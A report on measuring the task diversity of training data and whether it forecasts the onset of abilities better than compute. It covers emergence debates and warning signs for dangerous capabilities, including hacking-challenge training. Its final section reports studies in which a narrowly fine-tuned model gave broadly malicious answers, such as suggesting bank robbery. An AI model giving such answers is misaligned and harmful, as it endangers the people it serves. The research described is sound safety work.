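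A count also gives a task with one example the same weight as a task with a million. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. Leinster (2020) notes in *Entropy and Diversity* that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of great apes are human, so there is effectively only one. An effective count corrects for this. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes it as the number of types that an equally diverse collection would have if all its types were equally common.

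If pᵢ is the share of training examples that belong to task i, the exponential of entropy is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − p_M ln p_M)

and the inverse Simpson index is

1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_M²)

The sum of squares is the probability that two examples drawn at random come from the same task. Both measures equal M when all M tasks are equally common. They belong to a family called the Hill numbers, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, write as

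D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_M^q)^(1/(1−q))

Task diversity can be measured with Hill numbers, which give rare tasks less weight as the parameter q rises. The plain count of tasks has q = 0, the exponential of entropy is the limit as q approaches 1, and the inverse Simpson index has q = 2.

Suppose a data set has 1,000 tasks and each task's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the second most common task has half as many examples as the first. The most common task then supplies 13.4% of the examples, and the rarest supplies 0.013%. The entropy is 5.19 nats, and its exponential gives about 180 effective tasks. The squared shares add up to 0.0293, and the reciprocal of that sum gives about 34.

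This gap matters for any threshold stated as a count. Suppose the threshold is 400 equally common tasks, which is roughly what the string-replacement experiment found. All three measures would give 400 for those tasks. For the uneven data set, the plain count is well above the threshold, but the exponential of entropy is less than half the threshold and the inverse Simpson index is less than a tenth of it.

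The forecasts differ even more. If the tasks keep the same 1/rank pattern as their number grows, the exponential of entropy reaches 400 at about 3,600 tasks. The inverse Simpson index doesn't reach 400 until about 78 billion tasks, because the added tasks are so rare that they barely change the chance of drawing the same task twice. If the number of tasks doubled every year, the ability would be about two years away by the exponential of entropy and 26 years away by the inverse Simpson index.

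The experiments so far don't settle which measure to use. In the string experiment, a large imbalance hurt models trained on 1,000 rules but hardly affected those trained on 10,000. Rare tasks may also have enough examples to be useful, since the rarest of the 1,000 tasks would still have about 130 in a data set of one million. Researchers could compare the measures by locating the threshold at several levels of imbalance and checking which effective count stays the same.

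### The Vendi score

Other measures need no task labels. Many use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the exponential of entropy to unlabelled data. The user chooses a function that gives each pair of items a similarity, which is 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. These similarities fill a table with n rows and n columns. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_n, shows how the variation is divided among independent directions. The score is

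exp(−λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂ − … − λ_n ln λ_n)

For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the items are unrelated, 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, 1.22 if it is 0.9, and 1 if they are identical.

If every pair of items is either identical or unrelated, the Vendi score equals the exponential of entropy, so it also undercounts rare tasks. In an example from Pasarkar and Dieng, a collection with four classes scores only about 3 because some classes are rare. They therefore define versions with other values of q.

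The choice of similarity function can reverse a ranking of datasets by diversity. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) generated two sets of mathematics problems. One drew on 10,000 example problems and 100 personas (descriptions of imaginary people, used to vary the topic and wording), and the other on 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 problems from each set, a Vendi score based on embeddings was higher for the set with many personas, at 24.5 against 22.0. But the model trained on that set scored 38 on unseen benchmarks, against 55 for the model trained on the other set. The embeddings had reflected differences in topic more than in reasoning.

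Jung and colleagues got the ranking right with G-Vendi, which replaces the embeddings with gradients. These describe how a small model's weights would have to change to fit each example, so two problems count as similar if they would change the weights in similar ways. Across more than 300 training runs, G-Vendi's rank correlation with performance on unseen mathematics benchmarks was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the embedding version. At a given data size, performance rose gradually, without a jump, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the score.

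The Vendi score also has a ceiling, which can make it less useful for locating thresholds. Similarity is often calculated by multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results, and the score then can't exceed the number of entries in an embedding. For the eight-dimensional regression tasks, rescaled to equal length, 64 random tasks would score about 7.6 and 16,384 would score about 8.0. The transformer memorised when trained on 64 tasks and was near its threshold with 16,384, so this version of the score would barely reflect the difference. A similarity function that falls quickly with distance would separate the two cases better, but someone would have to choose how quickly it falls.

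### NovelSum

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, designed a measure specifically to predict how well instruction tuning works. NovelSum adds up a novelty value for each training example:

NovelSum = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n

vᵢ = the sum, over every other example j, of (1/rᵢⱼ) × √σⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of examples i and j. The rank rᵢⱼ is 1 if j is i's nearest neighbour, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Close neighbours therefore count most, and near-copies keep the total low. The density σⱼ is 1 divided by the total distance from j to its ten nearest neighbours in the full pool of available data. It increases distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and code, where texts with similar embeddings can still teach different things.

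Yang and colleagues selected 53 sets of 10,000 examples in various ways, including some with many duplicates, and tuned the open model LLaMA-3-8B on each. The correlation between NovelSum and performance on two instruction-following tests was 0.98. The average of two kinds of correlation was 0.97 for LLaMA and 0.90 for another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the rank weights lowered the LLaMA average to 0.55. Because σ depends on the full pool, two developers with different pools couldn't compare their scores directly.

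A correlation coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so a correlation of 0.98 is not evidence of a threshold. If the data sets were spread evenly along the diversity axis and performance jumped from one fixed level to another halfway along, the correlation would be 0.87. If the data sets were bunched at the two ends, the correlation could be close to 1 whether performance rose steadily between them or jumped.

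A high correlation also doesn't prove that a score measures diversity. The score may be tracking something else that improves performance, as Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how different the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these changes, and none ranked the sets reliably on all three. Some results also changed with the embedding model. A forecaster who saw a score rise might therefore not know whether the data had gained new tasks or a more even mix of old ones.

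### The Task2Vec diversity coefficient

In *Beyond Scale*, Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023) measure the diversity of the raw text used in pre-training. They treat a random batch of text as one task. For each batch, they fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2 and record how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. This list of numbers is the batch's Task2Vec embedding. The diversity coefficient is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of batches.

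The diversity coefficient was 0.158 for a collection of patents, 0.168 for medical abstracts and 0.246 for the Pile, a large mixed data set. Miranda and colleagues also trained models from scratch on the patents, the abstracts or both together, using the same number of tokens each time. The models trained on the combined data, which had a coefficient of 0.195, had the lowest loss on general web text. This fits the weak claim, but the combined data may have helped only because it resembles web text more closely than either source does. The comparison also covers only three levels of diversity.

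Random tokens scored highest, at 0.404, although they contain no useful task. The score also depends on how batches are drawn. A mixture of five sources scored 0.217 when each batch contained text from all of them, and 0.294 when each batch came from a single source.

The most serious problem for forecasting is that average distance hardly grows as tasks are added. If M tasks are equally common and completely unrelated, the average distance between two random examples is 1 − 1/M on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.99 for 100 tasks and 0.9999 for 10,000. The average can even rise when variety falls. If 100 tasks are spread evenly along a line of length 1, the average distance between two of them is 0.34. If half are then moved to each end, leaving only two distinct tasks, the average rises to 0.51. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) rules out such measures by requiring that a collection with duplicates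 never score higher than an otherwise similar one without them.

### Matching the training tasks to the target

All the measures so far describe only the training data, but the same data can prepare a model well for one ability and badly for another. Letey and colleagues worked out how much this matters for regression with linear attention.

They begin with a simple measure of mismatch. Suppose that the training and test tasks vary along the same d directions. If tᵢ is the variance of the training tasks in direction i, and cᵢ is the variance of the test tasks, the mismatch is

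(c₁/t₁ + c₂/t₂ + … + c_d/t_d)/d

The mismatch between training and test tasks is large when the test tasks vary most in directions where the training tasks varied little. For example, suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If the test tasks vary only in the first direction, with a variance of 2, the mismatch is 0.56, but it rises to 5 if that variance is in the second direction instead. The training data are identical in both cases, so any measure of their diversity would give the same value.

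The full measure replaces 1/tᵢ with a weight that also depends on the number of training tasks, the length of the prompts and the noise. It needs this weight because a model trained on few tasks can't learn the exact variance in every direction. In a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, the rank correlation between the full measure and the error on test tasks was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple version.

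Adding training tasks can raise the error when they match the test tasks poorly (see the section on theory). With few training tasks, concentrating training on the directions in which the test tasks varied most sometimes gave a lower error than a perfect match, because the model learned those directions well instead of learning all of them poorly. This advantage shrank as the number of tasks grew.

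*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found something similar in sequences of measurements. The experimenters grouped similar tasks into the branches of a tree and increased variety by drawing training tasks equally from every branch. Performance depended more on whether the resulting mix resembled the test tasks than on its diversity.

To use such a measure, a forecaster has to describe the target ability. That may be possible if the ability has a benchmark, but an ability that nobody has tested has no list of tasks to compare with the training data. Even a benchmark doesn't describe language tasks as a set of directions and variances.

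### Watching the trained model

It is also possible to skip the data and compare a model's performance on training tasks and held-out ones. In November 2026, Bai and Huang proposed the relative generalisation gap:

(E_new − E_train)/E_train

where E_new is the error on new tasks and E_train is the error on training tasks. A model with errors of 0.5 and 0.01 has a gap of 49, so it has mostly memorised. A model with errors of 0.2 and 0.1 has a gap of 1. In their small linear-attention networks, a gap of about 5 roughly separated memorising from generalising.

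The gap can shrink because a model gets worse at its training tasks. If the error on training tasks rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the error on new tasks stays at 0.6, the gap falls from 5 to 1, although the model does no better on new tasks. When Gu and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 24 to 192, the gap narrowed in both of their networks, but in the one with fixed features this was partly because it got worse at its training tasks. A model that fits its training tasks perfectly has an infinite gap, however well it does on new ones. Evaluators should therefore report both errors as well as the gap.

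The gap's main limitation is that it only shows a change already under way. Someone has to train the model and test it on new tasks before measuring the gap, so forecasters can't use it to predict an ability from the data alone. They could extend a trend across several models, but only if the gap starts to close early. In the scrambled-image experiments, the loss on new tasks rose before it fell, so forecasters would have had no warning from the gap.

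### Splitting and merging tasks

Researchers can divide the same data into tasks in different ways, and the choice affects some measures more than others. Suppose that a researcher relabels the earlier set of 1,000 tasks, splitting each into two equally common tasks with a similarity of 0.9, while different original tasks stay unrelated:

| Measure | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
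| Plain count | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Exponential of entropy | 180 | 359 |
| Inverse Simpson index | 34 | 68 |
| Vendi score | 180 | 219 |

The effective counts correct for uneven frequencies, but this relabelling still doubles them, along with the plain count. The forecasting formula would then predict the ability one doubling time earlier. The Vendi score rises by only 22%, and it would not change if the two halves were identical. Leinster recommends similarity-based measures for the same reason, because biologists often reclassify species.

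NovelSum and the Task2Vec coefficient don't use task labels, so relabelling doesn't affect them, although Task2Vec has a similar problem with the make-up of a batch. The measure of Letey and colleagues is only partly protected from relabelling. Splitting a task into identical halves doesn't change the variances, but the formula also includes the number of tasks, so counting both halves would give the wrong answer. Splitting can also distort the generalisation gap. If one half of a task is used for training and the other for the held-out test, the model will appear to handle a new task when it was trained on the same task under another name.

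Relabelling tasks affects similarity-based measures like the Vendi score least, but these measures depend on how similar two tasks are, not just whether they are the same. Different embedding models give different similarities for the same tasks. A threshold measured as a Vendi score of 200 with one embedding model would mean little with another, so forecasters would have to agree on a similarity function and then measure the threshold again.

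## Does task diversity predict onset better than compute?

Forecasters can already use training compute as a simple predictor of onset, so a measure of task diversity would have to predict onset better than compute or improve forecasts when combined with it. No published study appears to have compared the two on the same abilities in language models. Existing studies examine each separately, and newer methods predict onset without counting tasks.

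### What compute predicts well and badly

Compute predicts pre-training loss very accurately, as the Delphi forecast in the first section showed. It can also predict scores on an ability that has already begun to appear. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI has forecast such scores across a 1,000-fold range of compute.

Onset is much harder to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that were absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. They called them emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. The scores of Google's LaMDA models on the same test didn't jump until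 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster who used GPT-3's figure for LaMDA would have been wrong by a factor of five, which is about a year at the current growth rate of training compute.

When a score stays flat as models grow, people can also misjudge what the models lack. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model of much the same design, did better than guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so more scale was enough.

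Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data might lower it. Task diversity could therefore affect that scale, though they did not test this.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Exact-match scoring can turn steady progress on each token into a sudden rise in the score, as in the earlier 50-letter string example. When they used a score that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, they found smooth and predictable curves.

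Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they argued that this improvement couldn't be used to predict when the score would start to rise.

Later work found jumps in performance even with smooth scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the probabilities. All three scores began to improve only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still describes the suddenness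 of these abilities as contested.

A jump that comes from the metric may still matter to a forecaster. A program that is 95% correct may not run, so people who care whether a model can write working programs need to predict the all-or-nothing score.

### Does the objection apply to diversity thresholds?

Some of the results depend on how success was scored, including the jump in the string-replacement experiment, which required getting whole strings right. Goddard and colleagues counted a regression model as successful if its error was below 1% of the maximum, so a different cut-off would have moved the boundaries on their map. But scoring each level as solved or failed didn't produce a jump in CoinRun. The levels differed in difficulty, and the average rose gradually as agents solved more of them.

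The choice of horizontal axis can also make a gradual change look like a jump. In the string experiment, models went from never generalising to always generalising between 300 and 1,000 rules. That range looks like a jump on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000, where it takes up a tenth of the width, but like a slope on a linear axis from 0 to 1,000, where it takes up 70%. Plots against compute have the same weakness, but everyone at least agrees on how to count FLOP. Replacing a plain count of tasks with an effective count would stretch or squeeze the axis again.

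The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues largely avoids both problems. They used squared error, which is a smooth score, and looked for a reversal in the effect of extra data instead of a jump. Stretching the axis would move the reversal on a plot but could not remove it. Wurgaft and colleagues still dispute the result because it depends on measuring only the distance to ridge.

### Lucky and unlucky runs

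A third explanation for sudden jumps involves chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order.

At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one copy at each size would often have seen a jump. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a smooth measure of loss, so they weren't just an artifact of the metric.

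There was also a real minimum size. No one-layer copy succeeded, however wide it was. Highly successful copies appeared suddenly at three layers, though most copies of that size still failed. A forecaster would therefore want to know the smallest model that can learn an ability and how the odds of learning it improve as models grow beyond that size.

Since training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took a trained model with 0.5 billion weights, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. When they used a model with 1.5 billion weights, every copy reached that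 level with 10%. So the share of MMLU questions and the size of the model both changed the odds of success. However, the ability was modest, since the copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer.

Chance plays a similar role in ordinary pre-training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models with ten training runs at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million weights, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

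This makes a threshold estimated from a few runs unreliable. Suppose the chance of success is 20% with 1,000 training tasks, 40% with 2,000, 60% with 4,000, 80% with 8,000 and 100% with 16,000. A researcher who trains one model at each level and records the first success has a 20% chance of placing the threshold at 1,000 tasks and a 19% chance of placing it at 8,000 or more. Two researchers could therefore disagree by three doublings, or three years if the number of tasks doubles every year, without either making a mistake.

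More runs make the estimated success rate more precise, but slowly. When the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten runs and about 6 with 80.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning

The strongest alternative to counting tasks comes from Snell and colleagues. They found that a weak model fine-tuned on a task starts to beat chance earlier in pre-training than it would with prompting alone, and that more fine-tuning data makes this onset earlier still. They measured the shift at several amounts of data and used it to estimate when a model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

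They use pre-training loss, L, to measure how advanced a model is, and write its score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where B is the score before onset, E is the loss at which onset occurs and A is how quickly the score then rises. With D fine-tuning examples, the onset is at

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where the weak models supply k, α and C. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

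Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1, k is 0.03 and C is 1.75, with natural logarithms. The onset is then at a loss of 2.01 with 5,000 examples, 1.94 with 500, and 1.80 with the five examples in a prompt. A model with a loss of 1.95 would make progress after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples but not on 500. A forecaster could use results like these to predict that prompting will start to work at a loss of 1.80, before any model reaches that loss.

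Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion weights and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. For all four abilities they tested, the forecast onset was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the more advanced copies to see how early the method worked:

| Test | Content | Lead, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 |
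| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Judging grammar | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

If compute grows fivefold a year, these leads range from about 5 to 11 months. In a further experiment on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the researchers forecast an onset for LLaMA 2 at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody has been able to check this forecast. The method doesn't seem to have been tested on newer models either.

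The method also detects differences between training sets. OpenLLaMA V1 and V2 differ only in their training data, and the V2 models reached onset on MMLU at a higher loss, measured on the same text for both versions. The fine-tuning forecast correctly predicted that V2 would reach onset first. Forecasters could therefore account for better data without knowing whether the improvement came from its being more varied, cleaner or closer to the test.

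The method's main drawback is that it requires training examples for the ability. Snell and colleagues also expect it to work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills, and they don't know whether it works for very different kinds of network.

Other methods are designed to detect progress that a final score misses. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a model over expert-written solutions and record how highly it ranks each token the expert chose. They use these rankings to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. Their method requires worked solutions but not a count of tasks, as do the hinted forecasts of van Adrichem and colleagues.

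In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous token, which forms before an induction head does. Once this head appeared, Howe could forecast when each model would learn to copy repeated sequences, typically 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe's method works only on a run that has already started, so it can't help anyone decide whether to start one.

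### Compute levels go out of date

Developers' methods improve every year, so a fixed amount of compute produces more ability over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

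These are the costs of running a model, and prices also depend on chips and competition, so the figure doesn't show how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this more directly. It puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and compares their positions with the compute used to train them. The compute needed for a given level fell about sixfold a year, though the estimates ranged from no fall to a 50-fold one.

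If an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, it would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in two years if the requirement fell sixfold each year, or 4 × 10²¹ if it fell 50-fold each year. The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more at larger scales.

Better training methods also shorten the lead from fine-tuning. If compute grows fivefold a year, a lead equivalent to 4.3 times the compute lasts about 11 months. If each unit of compute also becomes six times as effective every year, that lead lasts about five months.

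Task diversity would be the better marker if the number of tasks needed for an ability stayed the same while the compute needed for it fell. Nobody can check this for commercial models, because developers don't publish comparable task counts. The estimate from Ho and colleagues doesn't separate better algorithms from better data, so more varied training could be one cause of the fall in compute. But the laboratory results give reason to expect that a task count would also go out of date. Larger models had higher thresholds in regression, carefully chosen tasks could replace a much larger random set, and adding written steps let models solve thousands of parity problems they had failed before.

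### A test that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this with a grid of training runs. Along one side they would increase the number of tasks while keeping compute the same, and along the other they would increase compute while keeping the same tasks. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

| If onset depends on | More tasks, same compute | More compute, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
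| Compute alone | No effect | The ability appears |
| Diversity alone | The ability appears | No effect |
| Both | The ability appears only with enough compute | The ability appears only with enough tasks |

If task diversity and compute both matter, the grid would also show whether more of one can make up for less of the other. Existing results conflict on how model size affects the number of tasks needed. In regression, a larger model needed more tasks to cross the threshold, but in instruction tuning, a larger model reached the same score with fewer. Researchers would have to vary model size and training length separately, because both raise compute but may have opposite effects.

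A useful version of this experiment could take relatively little compute if it tested only simple abilities. It would use eight task counts from 250 to 32,000, five compute levels from 10¹⁸ to 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and ten seeds for each combination, for a total of 400 runs. These would take about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is the output of roughly 140 A100 chips in a week and about 0.03% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Testing school mathematics would require a far larger grid, because the Delphi models showed no progress on it below 10²² FLOP.

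Researchers could use only the three lowest levels of compute to fit three formulas, which would predict thresholds from compute, the number of tasks, and both together. They would then need to publish the predicted thresholds for the top two levels before training those models. They should also run the fine-tuning method on the same models, since task counts would be of little use if they didn't predict thresholds better than that method.

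To check for false alarms, the test should also include abilities that no amount of training in the grid could produce, for example because every training task lacks a necessary part. Howe found that in a language where attention to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the early sign appeared in all ten models that could not learn to copy. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour as well removed these false alarms.

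Short, randomly generated programs would make good training tasks for such a grid, because researchers could produce as many as they liked and count them exactly. They could train models on the same number of sequences from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 programs, then measure how quickly each model learns real code or ordinary text. The results could supply a scaling law that the field lacks, relating the diversity of training data to generalisation as existing laws relate loss to compute. Researchers would then be able to calculate how many further examples of old tasks improve generalisation as much as one new task.

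### The closest studies

Several experiments in earlier sections cover part of the grid. Raventós and colleagues varied both axes, but only in regression, and they did not predict the threshold beforehand. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted held-out results, but only for familiar tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen came closest to predicting a threshold in advance, but only for artificial text.

Among studies of language models, the one by Zhao and colleagues probably comes closest to testing this, because they varied both the data and the model size and trained 80 copies for most combinations. But they changed the proportions of a mixture, not the number of tasks. Howe also describes work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who use batch size, context length and statistics on pairs of neighbouring tokens to predict when induction heads will form. Their success suggests that properties of the training data can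 help predict an onset, although these properties are not measures of task diversity.

No one seems to have published a forecast that uses a measured level of task diversity to predict the onset of an ability in a frontier model. The Mechanize forecast comes closest, but it gives no measured threshold, so a developer who trained on 5,000 environments without seeing the predicted change could not tell whether the forecast had failed.

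## Could a diversity measure warn of dangerous capabilities?

Early warning matters most for abilities that could do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, because developers and governments need time to prepare safeguards. The case for getting that warning from task diversity has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities depend on generalising beyond the training tasks.
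2. That generalisation has a task diversity threshold.
3. Someone can locate the threshold before a model crosses it.
4. Someone can see the diversity of the training tasks in time to act.

The argument depends on all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%.

### Known methods and new ones

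Finding an undiscovered software flaw requires generalisation almost by definition, since the flaw can't have been in the training data. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions an AI agent called Big Sleep that found a new vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program.

Other dangerous capabilities may need much less diverse training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's framework for managing catastrophic risks, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, while the one for novel weapons concerns models that can replace the few experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model might provide much of the help with known weapons by explaining what it has memorised, so it could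 be dangerous well below any diversity threshold.

One reply is that useful help with a known method still requires adapting it to a particular person's problems, which is a new task each time. That is plausible, but it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from the adaptation and how much from the facts. The premise is more likely to hold for novel weapons, hacking and automated research than for spreading existing knowledge, where a developer would learn more by checking which facts are in the training data than by counting tasks.

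### Evidence from hacking challenges

Zhuo and colleagues directly tested the effect of task diversity on a dangerous capability. They trained models on capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which a player exploits a vulnerable program to find hidden text. They collected 6,188 public write-ups of solutions to 4,610 challenges. One language model then played the competitor while another imitated the computer terminal, which let the researchers create training records without running the original programs.

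They fine-tuned models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the challenges, and tested them on three benchmarks. Scores mostly rose steadily with more training data. On a set of 91 high-school-level challenges, the 14-billion-weight model solved 60.4% without this training, 58.2% after training on 10% of the data and 73.6% after training on all of it. The smallest training set therefore gave no benefit, although the drop was only two challenges. Gains were smaller on challenges from professional competitions.

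There was no jump, but one could easily go unseen with only four levels across a tenfold range. The amount of data also rose with the number of challenges, because each challenge came with three training records. In another test, Zhuo and colleagues kept the challenges the same and raised the number of records per challenge from one to three. The same model's score on university-level challenges rose from 5.7% to 9.9%. Some of the gain in the main experiment may therefore have come from more data rather than more variety.

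*Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) found that agents trained on a broad set of network defence tasks generalised better than agents trained on a single task. Both studies are consistent with the weak claim, but neither locates a threshold, and both cover only cybersecurity. Researchers would need to repeat the experiments in biology and AI research before assuming the same pattern there.

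A gradual rise could still support a looser warning. A regulator could choose a score that matters and estimate how many tasks it takes to reach it. But the 14-billion-weight model gained only about 4.6 points on the high-school challenges each time the number of tasks doubled, and a test with 91 challenges has a standard error of about 5 points. Measurement error alone could therefore double or halve the estimate.

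### How much warning a threshold would give

Finding the threshold for a dangerous capability by training models until some cross it means building the kind of system that the warning was supposed to precede. Researchers could instead work with small models or harmless substitutes, such as invented programs with planted flaws, or fine-tune weaker models as Snell and colleagues did. Each method adds error because the threshold can change with model size, the choice of tasks and the use of written steps, so a realistic forecast would give a range.

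Suppose that the number of training tasks, M, triples every year, and that the ability appears at K tasks. The formula in the first section then gives the time left in years as

t = ln(K/M) / ln 3

If there are 20,000 tasks now and the best estimate of the threshold is 540,000, the ability is three years away. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the date could be wrong by

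ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 years

or about 15 months each way:

| True threshold | Time left |
|---|---|
| 135,000 tasks | 21 months |
| 540,000 tasks | 36 months |
| 2,160,000 tasks | 51 months |

A range this wide could still be useful. If safeguards take 18 months to prepare, a cautious developer would start when the earliest plausible date was 18 months away. That point is three months from now, at about 26,000 tasks. If the true threshold turned out to be the highest of the three, the developer would have started 30 months earlier than necessary.

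Faster growth in the number of tasks would shorten the warning. If the number rose fivefold a year, the earliest plausible date would be 14 months away, too soon to complete an 18-month programme. Assuming an error of a factor of four may also be optimistic. In regression, the thresholds of the smaller and larger transformers differed by a factor of about eight, and an error of that size would move the date by 23 months.

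### Seeing the tasks in time

Training tasks exist before training begins, so a developer can measure their diversity before any model has a dangerous capability. The developer can't test the model itself that early. Training compute can also be estimated in advance.

However, the number of tasks may not grow smoothly. Three earlier hacking benchmarks that Zhuo and colleagues list contained no training tasks. One project produced thousands by turning write-ups into simulated challenges. In the example above, a tenfold increase in a single step would equal 25 months of expected growth, which is longer than the shortest of the three estimates.

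The developer would at least know that such a step was coming. A rule could require developers to give notice before training on a much larger set of tasks, as they can before a large training run. Without such a rule, outsiders might learn of the increase only after release, when the warning would be little help.

### A harmful tendency is different from a capability

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. If such narrow training can make a model broadly harmful, a measure of task diversity would seem to miss an important danger.

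A diversity measure would give a warning, but of a dangerous tendency rather than a dangerous capability. A capability is something a model can do, while a tendency is something it is inclined to do. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, a suggestion that required no new capability.

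Wang and colleagues think that models learn to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens the malicious ones. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code.

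The number of different examples seems to matter. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on 500 different examples instead of 6,000, with the same number of training steps, the resulting model was less misaligned. But all the examples belonged to one narrow kind of task, so this is evidence about variety within a task, and it doesn't establish a threshold.

Wang and colleagues instead kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The internal pattern had already strengthened when 5% of the examples were bad, while the test for malicious answers still scored zero. Looking inside the model therefore gave an earlier warning of a harmful tendency than testing its behaviour did, and it didn't require counting tasks.

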